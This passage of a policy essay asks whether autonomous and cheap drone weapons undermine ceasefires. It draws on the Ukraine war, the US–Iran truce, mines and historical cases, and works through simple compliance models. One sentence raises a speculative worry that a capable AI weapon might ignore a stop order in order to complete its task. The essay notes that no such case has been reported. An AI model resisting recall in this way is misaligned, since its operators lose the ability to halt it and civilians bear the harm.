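*Managed Disorder* (Shapiro, Charap and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, applies similar reasoning to a future ceasefire in Ukraine. It opens with an imagined collapse in 2028, in which Russian armoured vehicles move towards the line, Moscow calls it routine, and within 48 hours the two sides are shooting and blaming each other. The scenario does not depend on new technology. The paper lists a drone incident as one possible trigger for renewed war, alongside artillery exchanges, troop movements, sabotage and political crises in either capital.

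The paper's main concern is incentives. Russia might accept a ceasefire because it believes delay favours it, then use the pause to rebuild its forces while Western support for Ukraine weakens. It might even prefer disorder, since ambiguous incidents allow it to test its opponents without open war. Shapiro and colleagues therefore propose to change what each side gains from restraint. Russia would get some sanctions relief immediately, but the sanctions would return automatically if it broke the rules. Europe would make progress towards EU membership depend on Ukraine's conduct. In the compliance condition, these measures raise L for both parties.

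Other analysts of the war also emphasize politics but disagree about what should come first. Chatham House's *How a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire could imperil Ukrainian and European security* (2026) warns that a rushed or poorly defined ceasefire would let Russian forces regroup and rearm. It predicts that Moscow would use any truce to push politically for limits on Ukraine's army. Quincy Institute's *A U.S. Peace Plan for Ukraine* argues that a ceasefire is unlikely until the parties agree on the outlines of a settlement. The Stimson Center thinks a full peace treaty is out of reach, but that a lasting ceasefire will probably require the parties to deal with some of their political disputes.

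If the parties' aims matter most, a truce they want should be able to survive violations. The peace process between the Colombian government and the FARC survived four deadly clashes in 2015 and 2016. Shapiro and colleagues also allow for minor violations. They suggest that the parties could move to the next stage of their plan after six to twelve months without major ones.

Cold War history also offers some support. Grauer reports that the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge studied several new military technologies from the period and found that they rarely created pressure to escalate a war by themselves. More often, they accelerated pressures that already had political or military causes.

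The compliance condition can show when the political view would be right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a violator has a 50% chance of being caught and blamed, and that the weights on future months add up to 9. It expects to lose 4.5 times L. If a violation with older weapons brings a gain of 20, a party keeps the truce as long as L is at least about 4.4. If cheap drones raise the gain to 40, L has to be at least about 8.9. The drones therefore change the decision only for parties with an L between those two values. A party with an L of 2 will break the truce with either weapon, and a party with an L of 15 will keep it.

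The political view assumes that few real parties are in that middle range, but nobody has measured how many are. The range also covers only deliberate violations, and a weapon that attacks by mistake can damage a truce whatever the parties' values of L.

No one in this group has compared ceasefires in which different weapons were used, so the claim that the weapon matters little is an inference from their focus on incentives. Yet Shapiro and colleagues propose, among other things, restricting long-range strike weapons near the line and setting up a military hotline to deal with drone incidents. Neither measure would be worth adopting if weapons made no difference. And if Russia benefits from ambiguity, as they argue, a weapon that is easier to disown would be especially useful to it.

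### The case that machines can help a truce hold

The best-developed optimistic argument is that technology can make ceasefires easier to monitor. A ceasefire in Ukraine would have a front line of more than 1,000 km, too long for observers to cover on foot or by car. *Enabling Peace* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), recommends layers of monitoring technology on land, at sea and in the air. With good equipment, fewer people could watch a larger area and report more accurately on what happened there. RAND's ceasefire guidelines, by Charap and colleagues, also include a plan to monitor the line with sensors.

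Benjamin Jensen, in CSIS's *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?* (2025), also calls for surveillance drones and real-time sensors, because ceasefires tend to fail early. He says most suffer minor failures within 10 days, and larger failures tend to come after 65 to 193 days. He goes further than GCSP and describes a force with drone swarms, artillery and fighter jets that could deter local attacks as well as record them.

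GCSP sees monitoring technology as an addition to human monitors, and says it can strengthen compliance only if someone follows up on violations. The parties would also have to consent to its use, and they might attack the equipment. Camera drones are not autonomous weapons, and a truce in which neither side had such weapons could still get most of the benefits of constant observation. Better monitoring is therefore a reason to use machines, but it does not by itself justify arming them.

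A stronger argument for the weapons themselves is that they may make a ground attack fail. Schwartz and colleagues argue that defenders with many drones can spot an advance early and send large numbers of precise weapons against exposed troops. They use the resulting bloody stalemate to explain why civil wars last so long, but expecting an attack to fail might also persuade a general not to try one during a truce. The point about truces is an inference, though it follows closely from Fearon's account, in which peace is easier to keep when striking first brings less of an advantage.

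Grauer describes a formal model of cyber weapons by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, in which a build-up on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. The pattern might also apply to drone swarms. If so, a truce would be most exposed to a surprise attack while both sides were still acquiring them.

How well drones defend also depends on who has them. In *Are All Wars Now Drone Wars?* (Bateman and Feldstein 2026), Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment objects that a defensive stalemate requires two evenly matched armies, and that most wars are unequal. His example is Gaza, where AI systems helped a much stronger military find targets faster. Even between equal armies, a strong defence against tanks does little to stop strikes from the air. Jensen expects violations in Ukraine to consist more of mass drone salvos than of armoured attacks across a demilitarised zone.

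Optimists can also point to what designers might build into the weapons. Altmann and Sauer, who oppose autonomous weapons, report supporters' claims that a machine feels no fear or anger and, because it has no need to protect itself, could wait longer before returning fire. That delay would be valuable along a ceasefire line, where a nervous soldier may start an exchange of fire by mistake. Designers might also program the weapon not to fire inside a demilitarised zone or after a set date. These applications to ceasefires are inferences, and the enemy would need some reason to believe that the limits were still in place. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomy is mostly software, which an owner could change back within minutes of an inspection.

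Records made during use could be harder to evade than inspections beforehand. Altmann and Sauer propose that weapons carry a "glass box" that securely records the data they exchange with their human operators. If someone suspected an illegal attack, the owner would hand the encrypted records to an international organisation. They designed this to check whether states were obeying a ban on autonomous weapons, but a joint commission could use similar records to find out whether a strike during a truce was ordered, unauthorised or caused by a fault. The commission would still depend on the owner to hand over the right records.

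A more unusual possibility is to automate the response to a violation. Leventoğlu and Slantchev argued that sides eager to settle cannot easily threaten to fight on for long, because carrying out the threat would hurt them too. An automated system would carry it out despite that harm, unless someone programmed it not to. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports experiments indicating that automation can make nuclear threats more credible for this reason. Nobody has tested this for ceasefires, and a nuclear threat is an extreme case, but automatic retaliation might in principle make the penalty for cheating more believable.

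A system that retaliates automatically would also make mistakes much more harmful. If it had a 10% chance each month of reacting to a false alarm and ending the truce, the truce would have only a 28% chance of lasting a year, even if neither side cheated. This risk would offset part of the added deterrence. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, designed to ensure nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were killed, had the same trade-off. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that, once triggered, it would have left little chance to override the attack or de-escalate.

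Optimists reply that armed forces have good reasons to avoid such systems. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, observes that militaries want weapons that work and that they control. Tired, angry and badly trained people also make fatal errors, some of which better software might prevent. Horowitz was writing mainly about nuclear forces, and found plausible arguments on both sides but no empirical evidence to settle the question. He suggests that each side may be right at a different time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much at first and too little later, even after it has improved. If so, the danger of accidents during a ceasefire would be greatest in the first years after an army adopts autonomous weapons, when its operators are most likely to believe a false alarm.

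### Five questions on which the views part

The disagreement is about five factual questions, which concern recall, cost, attribution, verification and spoilers (actors that use violence to wreck or change a ceasefire or peace process). Few of the writers above address all five, so many of the predictions below are inferences from their general arguments.

| Question | If the weapons weaken truces | If politics decides | If machines help |
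|---|---|---|---|
| **Recall:** can forces stop weapons they have already released? | Often they cannot, and some truces collapse after attacks that nobody wanted. | Late or mistaken strikes occur, but parties that want the truce explain them and carry on. | Built-in time limits, boundaries and stop commands keep such strikes rare. |
| **Cost:** do cheap launches encourage violations? | Yes. Small strikes and surprise attacks both become more common. | Violence rises and falls with political aims and negotiations, whatever a launch costs. | Cheap weapons help defenders more, so fewer commanders attempt an advance. |
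| **Attribution:** can the victim find out who ordered an attack? | Less often, so attackers escape punishment or the wrong party is blamed. | Proof matters little, because parties accept or reject it according to their interests. | Sensors and onboard records identify more of those responsible. |
| **Verification:** can monitors tell whether the parties are complying? | Inspectors cannot see a weapon's software, and small drones are easy to hide. | Monitors can count violations, but this has little effect unless governments act on the reports. | Fewer monitors can cover a longer line, and they miss less. |
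| **Spoilers:** can more actors wreck a truce? | Yes. Armed groups can afford the weapons, and outside states can supply them quietly. | Spoilers succeed mainly when one of the main parties wants an excuse to fight. | Better surveillance exposes spoilers and helps the main parties show that they were not involved. |

Recall offers the clearest test of the political view. If two governments plainly wanted a truce but lost it to a strike neither had ordered, political will would not have been enough. The effect of cost is harder to test. Armies that expect a truce to fail also buy more drones, so a rise in violations after they buy them would not show that the drones were the cause. A rise in violations when launches became cheaper but the parties' aims stayed the same would be more informative.

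The answer may also depend on the kind of attack. Drones could discourage an armoured advance, as optimists expect, and still make it more tempting to hit a power station from hundreds of kilometres away. A truce under these conditions might hold the front line in place without stopping the strikes behind it.

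## Can weapons already released be stopped when a truce begins?

When a truce takes effect, some weapons may still be in the air, others may be in place and still armed, and some units may not have heard about the truce. Recall means stopping, diverting or disarming a weapon after its release. Whether recall is possible depends less on how sophisticated the weapon is than on whether an order can still reach it. If no order can, the risk depends on how long the weapon stays dangerous.

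### Weapons in flight

A weapon with people aboard is the easiest to call back. The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week truce on 7 April 2026, and the next morning a B-52 bomber landed in England with its weapons still under its wings. The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026) treats this as a sign that commanders had cancelled its mission. A remotely piloted drone is nearly as easy to stop, unless jamming cuts its radio link. If that happens, the drone may land, crash, or finish the attack if its software has already locked on to a target.

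Many long-range one-way attack drones have no link to their operators. Crews load the target's coordinates before launch, and after that only a fault, an empty tank or enemy air defences will stop the drone from reaching it. Nobody can call back a ballistic missile either, but its flight lasts minutes, while a slow drone can fly for hours.

Designers can also build in limits that work without a communications link. A timer can disarm a weapon after a set hour, and a geographic limit can keep it from attacking outside a set area. Crews have to set both before launch, and they may not yet know when a truce will start or where its lines will run. A geographic limit also requires the weapon to track its position accurately, which an enemy can prevent by jamming or faking satellite navigation signals.

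Armies have good wartime reasons to build drones without a communication link, because the enemy can jam it. Leys notes that commanders may also cut weapons off from wireless communication to protect them from hacking. Radio signals can also reveal a drone, and Zakharchenko (2026), in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia*, reported that Russia's new AI-equipped drones might evade conventional detection systems. A design that makes a drone harder for the enemy to stop can therefore also leave its owner unable to control it when a truce begins.

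The other side can still shoot down drones already in flight. Ukrainian forces first intercepted AI-equipped Russian drones in late June 2026, according to sUAS News' *Ukraine's Defense Forces Down Russian AI-Equipped "Molniya" Drones for the First Time* (2026). In principle, a government that wanted to save a truce could warn its opponent where its drones were heading, although this would reveal their routes and perhaps their launch sites.

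### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, Russian Molniya drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. One hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men. According to *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report based on information from Ukrainian investigators, commanders and drone experts, an onboard computer guided the drone, not a pilot.

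People had chosen the petrol station and programmed the drone to fly there. Once it was close, its computer selected the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which its developers had trained it to recognise. The drone then failed to get around a nearby building. By the usual definition this was a fully autonomous weapon, although the computer selected only among objects at a place people had already chosen.

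Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) reports that the drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found small commercial Nvidia computers, stored images of the terrain, and code showing what kinds of objects the drones would attack. Nearly all of this comes from Ukrainian officials. Times reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the article shows no wreckage from the drone that killed the civilians.

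The drone could not be recalled because it had no antenna, not because it had a computer. But the computer gives armies a new reason to do without a radio link. Kramer explains that a drone that picks its own target can be more accurate than one sent to coordinates, and that it needs no pilot at a time when pilots have become prime targets themselves.

Ukraine has reportedly also tested such weapons. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), a Ukrainian defence industry figure described a test of ten drones that killed Russian soldiers with "no connection to the drone at all". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

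No truce covered either place at the time, so these cases show only that armies have begun to use autonomous weapons they cannot recall. The flights were probably also short. Zaporizhzhia is close enough to the front for a small drone to reach it in well under an hour, so if a truce had begun during such an attack, any stray strikes would have ended within an hour.

### Stopping launches early

Long-range drones can keep arriving for hours after a truce begins. Suppose, with invented figures, that an army launches 25 drones an hour and each flies for five hours before it strikes. At any moment, 25 × 5 = 125 drones are in the air. If a fifth of them have no communications link, 25 will strike after the truce begins unless the enemy shoots them down, even if the army recalls the other 100. If jamming also blocks the recall of one in ten linked drones, the total rises to 35.

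The army can prevent the 25 strikes if it stops launching drones without a link five hours before the truce. If it stops only three hours before, 10 drones without a link (2 × 25 × 1/5), launched in the previous two hours, will still be flying when the truce begins.

An army that stops launching early gives up hours of strikes while its enemy may carry on, which is a small version of the commitment problem. The two sides could share this loss by agreeing on a time for the last launch as well as a time for the last explosion.

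Stopping launches early works for drones because they eventually run out of fuel. A weapon that waits for its target, such as a mine, may stay active for months or indefinitely, compared with the drone's five hours of flight. An army that lays 25 battery-powered mines a day, each of which works for 200 days, has 5,000 live mines after 200 days. To have none left when a truce starts, it would have to stop laying them 200 days earlier, and governments rarely know the date of a truce that far ahead. A simple pressure mine has no battery to run down, so stopping early only limits how many mines there are.

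### Weapons that wait

Mines regularly outlast the wars they were laid in. Cambodia's civil war ended in the 1990s, but its mines still kill and injure people.

Timers help with newer mines. American forces can set some of their scatterable mines to destroy themselves after four hours, 48 hours or 15 days, and if that mechanism fails, the mine stops working when its battery dies. Some treaties require such features. But no mechanism is perfectly reliable, and if 1% of 10,000 mines fail to destroy themselves on time, 100 are still live. Soldiers can switch off some other mines by wire or by a coded radio signal, but wires break, and radio travels badly through water. If a mine has no working timer or link, somebody has to find and remove it, which is much easier if the army that laid it kept accurate maps.

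Some waiting weapons are easier to stop. Drone crews in Ukraine sometimes land an FPV drone beside a road and leave its camera on until a vehicle passes. The pilot still decides whether to attack, so an order to the pilot is enough, and even without one the battery will eventually run out.

Mines have seldom ended truces, partly because armies expect them and because land mines stay in place, so soldiers can mark a minefield and keep out of it. A weapon that moves while it waits, such as an armed underwater drone on patrol, would be harder to avoid, because its owner might not know where it was and so might be unable to tell the other side which waters to stay out of.

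Even a mine that stays in place can cause a crisis if nobody is sure when it was laid. In August 2015, mines maimed two South Korean soldiers in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. South Korea accused the North of planting them recently, which the North denied. The two sides exchanged artillery fire before negotiators ended the crisis, and the armistice survived.

### Units the order has not reached

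British and American negotiators signed a peace treaty at Ghent on 24 December 1814. The news had not crossed the Atlantic by 8 January 1815, when British troops attacked New Orleans and lost about 2,000 men killed, wounded or captured. The war would legally end only when both governments had ratified the treaty. Britain had done so in December, and the United States followed in February despite the battle. The treaty also allowed for slow news at sea. It required each side to return ships captured more than 12 days after ratification off most of the North American coast, and extended that period to as much as 120 days in the most distant waters.

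Radio shortened the delay in getting ceasefire orders to distant forces but did not end it. Admiral Karl Dönitz ordered German submarines to stop fighting from the morning of 5 May 1945. That day U-853 sank an American coal ship off Rhode Island, and on 7 May U-2336 sank two merchant ships off Scotland. The commander of U-2336 said he had not received the order. Nobody knows whether U-853 had received it, because American warships sank the submarine and killed its whole crew. The attacks did not endanger the German surrender, but Germany could not have kept fighting. They therefore reveal little about a truce between two armies that can.

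The truce between the United States and Iran is a better test. Iran fired 155 missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states on 8 April 2026, after the truce had taken effect, and 14 drones the next day, according to *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026). This update comes from JINSA, an American institute that advocates close security ties with Israel. As far as is known, people chose the targets and launched the weapons, so the case concerns slow orders rather than autonomy.

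Iran had spread command among its units so that they could keep fighting if the enemy hit their headquarters. The American military said it had destroyed more than 2,000 command sites. Pete Hegseth, the US war secretary, said in a briefing transcribed by CNN (2026) that the Iranians "can't really talk and coordinate" and might still shoot here and there. The War Zone reported that Iran said word of the truce would take time to reach its forces. If these accounts are right, the United States and Israel had destroyed part of the network that Iran needed to order its units to stop.

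Cicurel and colleagues think that broken communications explain only part of the firing, and that Tehran also had an incentive to let some of it continue to influence the talks. Israel also carried out more strikes on Iran after the truce began, so some of the Iranian fire may have been retaliation. The fall from 155 launches to 14 would look much the same whether the order was spreading slowly or Iran had simply made its point.

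Soldiers cut off from their commanders can learn of a truce from a news broadcast, from a messenger, or by noticing that the other side has stopped shooting. They can also refuse to believe what they hear, as the Japanese soldier Hiroo Onoda did when he kept fighting in the Philippines until 1974. An autonomous weapon can act only on the signals its designers provided for. If the designers require a coded order from its owner, so that the enemy cannot fake one, no broadcast or message from the other side will switch it off.

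### Machines beyond the reach of new orders

Leys bases an argument about ceasefires on this difference. In his most relevant scenario, the United States and China go to war in the South China Sea and destroy much of each other's satellite communications. Before losing contact, American commanders send out a few stealthy autonomous submersibles with orders to sink any Chinese naval ship they encounter. Two weeks later, the UN brokers a ceasefire. During the talks, one of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit they cannot call the others off until they restore their satellites, and China ends the negotiations.

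In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), Leys calls this the "Battle of New Orleans" problem. His example is the CAPTOR, a torpedo that waits in an underwater capsule. If it lost contact before a ceasefire and detected an enemy vessel once the ceasefire had begun, it could still fire. Leys thinks such an attack might end the peace talks and destroy the credibility of one side's promise to hold its fire.

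In Leys's scenario, the United States wants to keep its word but cannot, unlike a state in Fearon's commitment problem, which might gain by breaking its word. Better penalties or closer monitoring would not help, because the United States has no decision left for them to influence.

Leys also discusses an idea described by Jeremy Straub, that a state could use swarms that cannot contact their commanders as a deterrent. An enemy that knows nobody can call off an attack cannot expect to negotiate an end to it. But ending a war requires assurances as well as threats, and a state cannot credibly promise to stop weapons it cannot recall. Leys contrasts these weapons with Japanese holdouts such as Onoda, whom he calls essentially harmless, so Japan could still credibly promise peace. Onoda and his companions could not have sunk a cruiser, though they are thought to have killed about 30 islanders.

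These imagined cases depend on choices that a navy could make differently. The submersibles have no timer, but a ten-day limit would have ended their patrol before the ceasefire. They also rely entirely on satellites. Navies already use very low-frequency radio from stations on land to send short messages to submerged submarines, and a submersible with a suitable receiver might get a stop order that way. The United States could also have told China about the patrol as soon as talks began. That would have exposed some of its most secret weapons, so it might have kept quiet and hoped that the submersibles met no Chinese ships. The scenario is most convincing here, because the government would have the strongest reasons for silence when a warning mattered most.

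A more speculative worry is that a capable AI system might resist recall, for example by ignoring a stop order so that it can complete its task. Nobody has reported a weapon doing this in the field, and the software in the Zaporizhzhia drones seems to have done little more than follow terrain and recognise objects. In the problem Leys describes, the weapon continues because the stop order never reaches it.

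### Whether stray strikes end truces

The effect of a stray strike on a truce depends on how often the victim tolerates such strikes. Suppose one occurs on 2% of days. If each one ends the truce, the truce lasts 1/0.02 = 50 days on average. If only one in ten does, the daily risk of collapse falls to 0.2% and the truce lasts 500 days on average. Its chance of lasting a full year rises from less than 0.1% to about 48%.

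Forgiving stray strikes can also deter deliberate cheating. In the earlier example, a party stood to gain 40 from a violation, valued peace at 10 a month and had a 90% chance of being caught and blamed. If every stray strike ends the truce, the truce has only about a 55% chance of lasting 30 days, so the party has little future peace to lose and its expected loss from cheating is about 9. If only one stray strike in ten ends the truce, the expected loss is about 50, enough to deter the violation.

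The 2% daily risk is an invented figure, and a constant rate suits only weapons that wait for a target. Drones already in flight would strike within hours, and a unit that had missed the order would usually hear of it within days. Nobody has measured real rates. The most hopeful recent case is a six-day truce in Oleshky, a Russian-occupied city in southern Ukraine, in October 2026. Arhirova (2026) reported in *A ceasefire in a devastated Ukrainian city holds* that officials on both sides counted no violations in the first 30 hours, while Russia claimed to have shot down 531 Ukrainian drones elsewhere in a single night. The two armies could evidently keep their drones away from one small area while launching hundreds at others. But even with a 2% daily risk, a truce would have a more than 97% chance of lasting 30 hours without a stray strike, so we can infer little about the rate from the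 quiet start.

The truces with Iran are better evidence of how victims respond. When Iran and Israel stopped fighting in June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) recorded one Iranian missile attack six minutes after the truce began and another more than three hours later. The first may have been launched before the truce, since the flight to Israel takes more than ten minutes, but the second must have been launched after it began. Israel responded without resuming its campaign, and the truce appeared to hold.

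In April 2026 the 155 missiles and drones did not end the truce either. Hegseth said ceasefires can take time to take hold, the Daily Herald reported. Four weeks later, after a large missile attack on the United Arab Emirates and attacks on two American destroyers, he still said the ceasefire was not over, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ceasefire is ongoing despite Iran’s missile attacks* (2026). By then Iran had also fired at commercial ships nine times, Summers (2026) reported in *Pentagon says Iran ceasefire ‘not over’*, but the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff said Iran's attacks were below the threshold of "major combat operations". Yet US Central Command later called a single missile fired at Kuwait an "egregious ceasefire violation", according to Task & Purpose (2026). Iran and Israel resumed firing at each other in June and stopped again after President Trump called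 for an end to it, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

These responses support the view that politics decides whether a truce survives a violation. Washington wanted the truce and set the threshold for a serious violation high enough to preserve it. But the attacks were also easier to forgive because everyone expected some firing on the first day and air defences stopped much of it. On 8 April, the Emirates reported intercepting 17 ballistic missiles and 35 drones, and Kuwait four missiles and 42 drones, according to Fox News. If one of them had killed several hundred people, Washington might have found it much harder to wait. None of the attacks is known to have involved a fully autonomous weapon, and no documented case shows how a government responds when such a weapon breaks a truce by itself.

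### "The machine did it" as an excuse

Governments sometimes accept that a deadly attack was a mistake if they have reasons to. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. Iraq apologised and called the attack an error. The United States, which favoured Iraq in its war against Iran, accepted the explanation.

Leys thinks autonomy could make such an explanation easier to accept. In another of his scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians, and Russia blames a fault in the autonomous targeting system. Nobody can check the claim, but the United States, under pressure from Turkey to retaliate, can use it to justify a diplomatic response. Leys writes that "if there is no one to blame, there is no one to bomb". An attack that destroys only equipment may also be easier to forgive.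 He compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten sailors in January 2016 with the muted response when China seized an unmanned US Navy submersible that December.

But Leys also cites a study in which people held civilian and military leaders no less responsible for harm, including lethal malfunctions, when the weapon was autonomous. He adds that national leaders may retaliate anyway to show that attacks on their forces have consequences. And if the excuse works, a cheater can use it too. In the example above, a party that could pass off a deliberate strike as an accident would face only a tenth of the usual chance of punishment. Its expected loss would fall from about 50 to 5, so a gain of 40 would again make cheating worthwhile.

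The excuse that a weapon malfunctioned should become less convincing each time a government uses it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its opponent is cheating. An honest opponent's weapons go astray on 2% of days, while a cheater attacks on 10% of days and blames the machine each time. After one strike in a month, the government should lower its estimate of the chance of cheating to about 10%, because a cheater would probably have struck more often. After four strikes in a month, it should raise the estimate to about 94%. A cheater could avoid suspicion by striking rarely, but it would gain less.

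A government that truthfully blames a machine for an attack during a truce clears itself of bad faith, but it also admits that it cannot control its own weapons. The victim then has to ask how many more are still active. In Leys's South China Sea scenario, China ends the talks after this admission.

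## Do cheap launches make violations and surprise attacks more attractive?

Cheap weapons might tempt a party to carry out small attacks while a truce continues, or to save up weapons and reopen the war with a surprise attack. A surprise attack is much harder to make worthwhile, because it has to leave the attacker better off in the war that follows, whereas the gain from a small attack only has to outweigh the punishment it brings.

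### What a lower price changes

In the compliance condition, suppose a party would lose 90 if the truce ended, and q, its chance of being caught and blamed, is 0.6. It then expects to lose 54 by cheating. If an attack worth 60 costs 20, the gain is 40, which is less than the expected loss, so the party does not attack. If the same attack costs 1, the gain is 59 and the party attacks. It attacks whenever the cost is below 6.

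Real prices have fallen at least as steeply. A Tomahawk cruise missile costs about $2 million. Most estimates for a Shahed, an Iranian one-way attack drone that Russia also builds, are between $20,000 and $50,000, and an FPV drone costs a few hundred dollars. Older kinds of attack also put people at risk, since soldiers on a raid might die and a pilot might be captured. Remotely piloted drones already avoid most of that risk. Full autonomy would also save the pilot's time, but the onboard computer adds to the price of each drone.

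A cheap attack can also be expensive for the defender when it fails. Firing a Patriot interceptor at a Shahed drone costs about $4 million. Ukraine has narrowed the gap between the costs of attack and defense with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each.

But a strike by one cheap drone is seldom worth close to 60. Suppose an FPV drone costs 1 and destroying a lorry with it is worth 3 to the attacker. The gain of 2 is tiny compared with an expected loss of 54, but the attacker faces that loss only if the victim would end the truce, and few governments would do that over a lorry. The victim can destroy one of the attacker's lorries instead. At q = 0.6, a reply that does 3 in damage means an expected loss of 1.8, just short of the gain. A reply that does 4 in damage raises the expected loss to 2.4, which is enough to deter the strike. Drones are cheap for the victim too, so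 it can afford to reply this way and keep the truce.

Retaliating in kind can also escalate the fighting. Because an attacker sometimes escapes blame, retaliation deters it only if the harm exceeds what the attacker gained from the original strike. If the attacker treats the retaliation as a new offence and responds in the same way, the exchange grows.

High launch costs also used to prevent minor attacks without any need for deterrence, because an attack worth 3 made no sense at a cost of 20. At a cost of 1, every lorry within range is worth hitting unless the other side is likely to retaliate. The model therefore predicts more small violations where launches are cheap, but not necessarily more collapsed truces.

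### Three days in May 2026

Russia and Ukraine fought with huge numbers of cheap drones in 2026, so their short truces offer a test of whether cheap launches make violations more attractive. Each first declared its own truce around 9 May, when Russia celebrates the Soviet victory over Nazi Germany. Both truces collapsed almost immediately (Höller, 2026, *Dueling Victory Day ceasefires for war in Ukraine collapse almost immediately*). On 8 May the two governments agreed to a US-mediated truce from 9 to 11 May.

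Long-range strikes then almost stopped. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Sitrep for May 9-11, 2026* (2026), from an independent group that tracks the war through open sources, reports that there were none. This slightly overstates the lull, because the group also lists a drone raid that injured six people in Chechnya, hundreds of kilometres from the front. But President Zelensky also said that Moscow had refrained from large air and missile attacks, and he had no obvious reason to make Russia look good.

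On a usual day in May, each side sent a hundred or more drones at the other. Ukraine reported shooting down 3,500 Russian drones that month, or about 113 a day (Struck-Feshchenko, *Russia to Double Jet Drone Strikes to 50%*, 2026). Russia claimed 9,418 Ukrainian drones, or about 304 a day, its highest monthly total until then (ABC News, *Ukraine scales up drone attacks in Moscow, across Russia to record highs*, 2026). Both figures are the defenders' own claims and leave out the drones that got through, but they are good enough to show that the drop was large.

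Fighting continued near the front line. Conflict Intelligence Team counted six civilians killed and 61 injured on 9 and 10 May, most of them in drone attacks. Drones hit cars, a fire engine and, in Russia's Belgorod region, a supermarket and a pharmacy. People probably piloted most of these drones. One that hit a block of flats in Kharkiv was a Molniya, the model used in the autonomous strike on Zaporizhzhia two months later, but there is no evidence that the drone in Kharkiv chose its own target.

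Long-range strikes nearly ceased on 9 May, although drones cost the same as the day before. Cheap launches evidently do not make such violations inevitable. Conflict Intelligence Team attributes the lull to a political motive, the Russian authorities' wish for a fairly calm holiday, and expected large air attacks to resume afterward. On 12 May, Zelensky said Russia had chosen to end the "partial silence", according to *Прекращение огня*, a page on ceasefires from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua.

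The pause may have postponed strikes more than it prevented them. An army that holds back 113 drones a day for three days still has about 340 drones to launch on the fourth. *UN Warns Ukraine War Growing Deadlier for Civilians* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that the United Nations found more civilians were killed or injured in May than in April because long-range attacks had intensified.

Who gives the order may explain better than price why the expensive long-range drones stopped and the cheap FPV drones kept flying. A headquarters plans long-range strikes and can cancel them all with one decision, whereas thousands of small units along the front have their own FPV drones and an enemy in view. Infantry assaults also continued despite heavy losses, so low cost alone does not explain which attacks went on.

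### Why the counts prove little

Russia's defence ministry said it had recorded 23,802 Ukrainian violations by 11 May (Pruchnicka and Papachristou, 2026, *Ukraine and Russia fight on despite US-mediated ceasefire*). Ukraine's General Staff reported 180 battlefield clashes in 24 hours. The two sides were counting different things, so these numbers do not mean that Ukraine broke the truce far more often. A clash can last for hours and involve dozens of drones, each of which the Russian ministry would count separately.

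SuperOmsk's *В Минобороны России заявили о нарушении перемирия ВСУ* (2026) gives the Russian Defence Ministry's count of alleged Ukrainian violations for a single day. Drone strikes make up 6,331 of them, or about 90%, alongside 676 shellings and eight ground attacks. But if a unit replaces one ten-round mortar barrage with ten FPV drones, the count rises from one to ten with no increase in explosions. When recorded violations rise as armies buy more drones, the increase is therefore partly a result of how the armies count violations.

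The same statement dates the truce from midnight on 8 May, when Russia's unilateral truce began, a day before the agreed one. The running total of 23,802 suggests that the ministry counted from then, since at about 7,000 violations a day, three days would have produced about 21,000 and two only about 14,000. Some of the alleged violations apparently took place on a day when Ukraine had not yet agreed to stop attacking.

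The problem is worse in the figures for 2025. Kommersant's *Как соблюдались перемирия на Украине* (2026), a Russian newspaper's list of the war's truces, gives these Russian counts:

| Truce | Did Ukraine agree? | Violations alleged by Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Easter, April 2025 (30 hours) | Declared by Putin; Ukraine said it would respond in kind | 4,900 |
| Victory Day, May 2025 (three days) | No, it asked for at least 30 days | More than 14,000 |

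Ukraine similarly accused Russia of more than 2,900 violations over Easter 2025, although Zelensky also said there had been no air-raid alerts on Easter Sunday. Putin acknowledged some decline in Ukrainian activity. These admissions are more informative than either side's total because each leader was conceding something in the enemy's favour. They also match the pattern of May 2026, when there were fewer air attacks but fighting continued at the front.

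Russia counted more truce violations in 2026 than in 2025. In August 2026, Mikhail Galuzin, a Russian deputy foreign minister, cited 6,558 for that year's Easter truce and 30,383 for its Victory Day truce. *МИД РФ напомнил о тысячах нарушений Украиной предыдущих перемирий* (Popov, 2026) reports that he described these as increases of 20% and 46% on 2025. The actual increases are 34% and 116%. Even these are not like-for-like comparisons, because the Easter truce was two hours longer in 2026 and Ukraine never accepted the Victory Day truce in 2025. No outside mission observed the whole front in either year, and both armies described much of their own fire as a response to the other's.

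The figures therefore cannot show whether cheaper or more plentiful drones caused more violations. To find out, observers would have to count the same kinds of event on both sides, before and during a truce that both had accepted.

### Cheap drones that stayed on the ground

The six-day Oleshky truce of October 2026, across the Dnipro river from Kherson, came closer to such a test. Neither side reported a violation, according to The Straits Times' *Longest truce of Ukraine war ends in Kherson* (2026). *Russia's longest ceasefire or Putin's PR stunt?* (Lastovyria and Khelemendyk, 2026) also describes two days in Kherson without drones or shelling.

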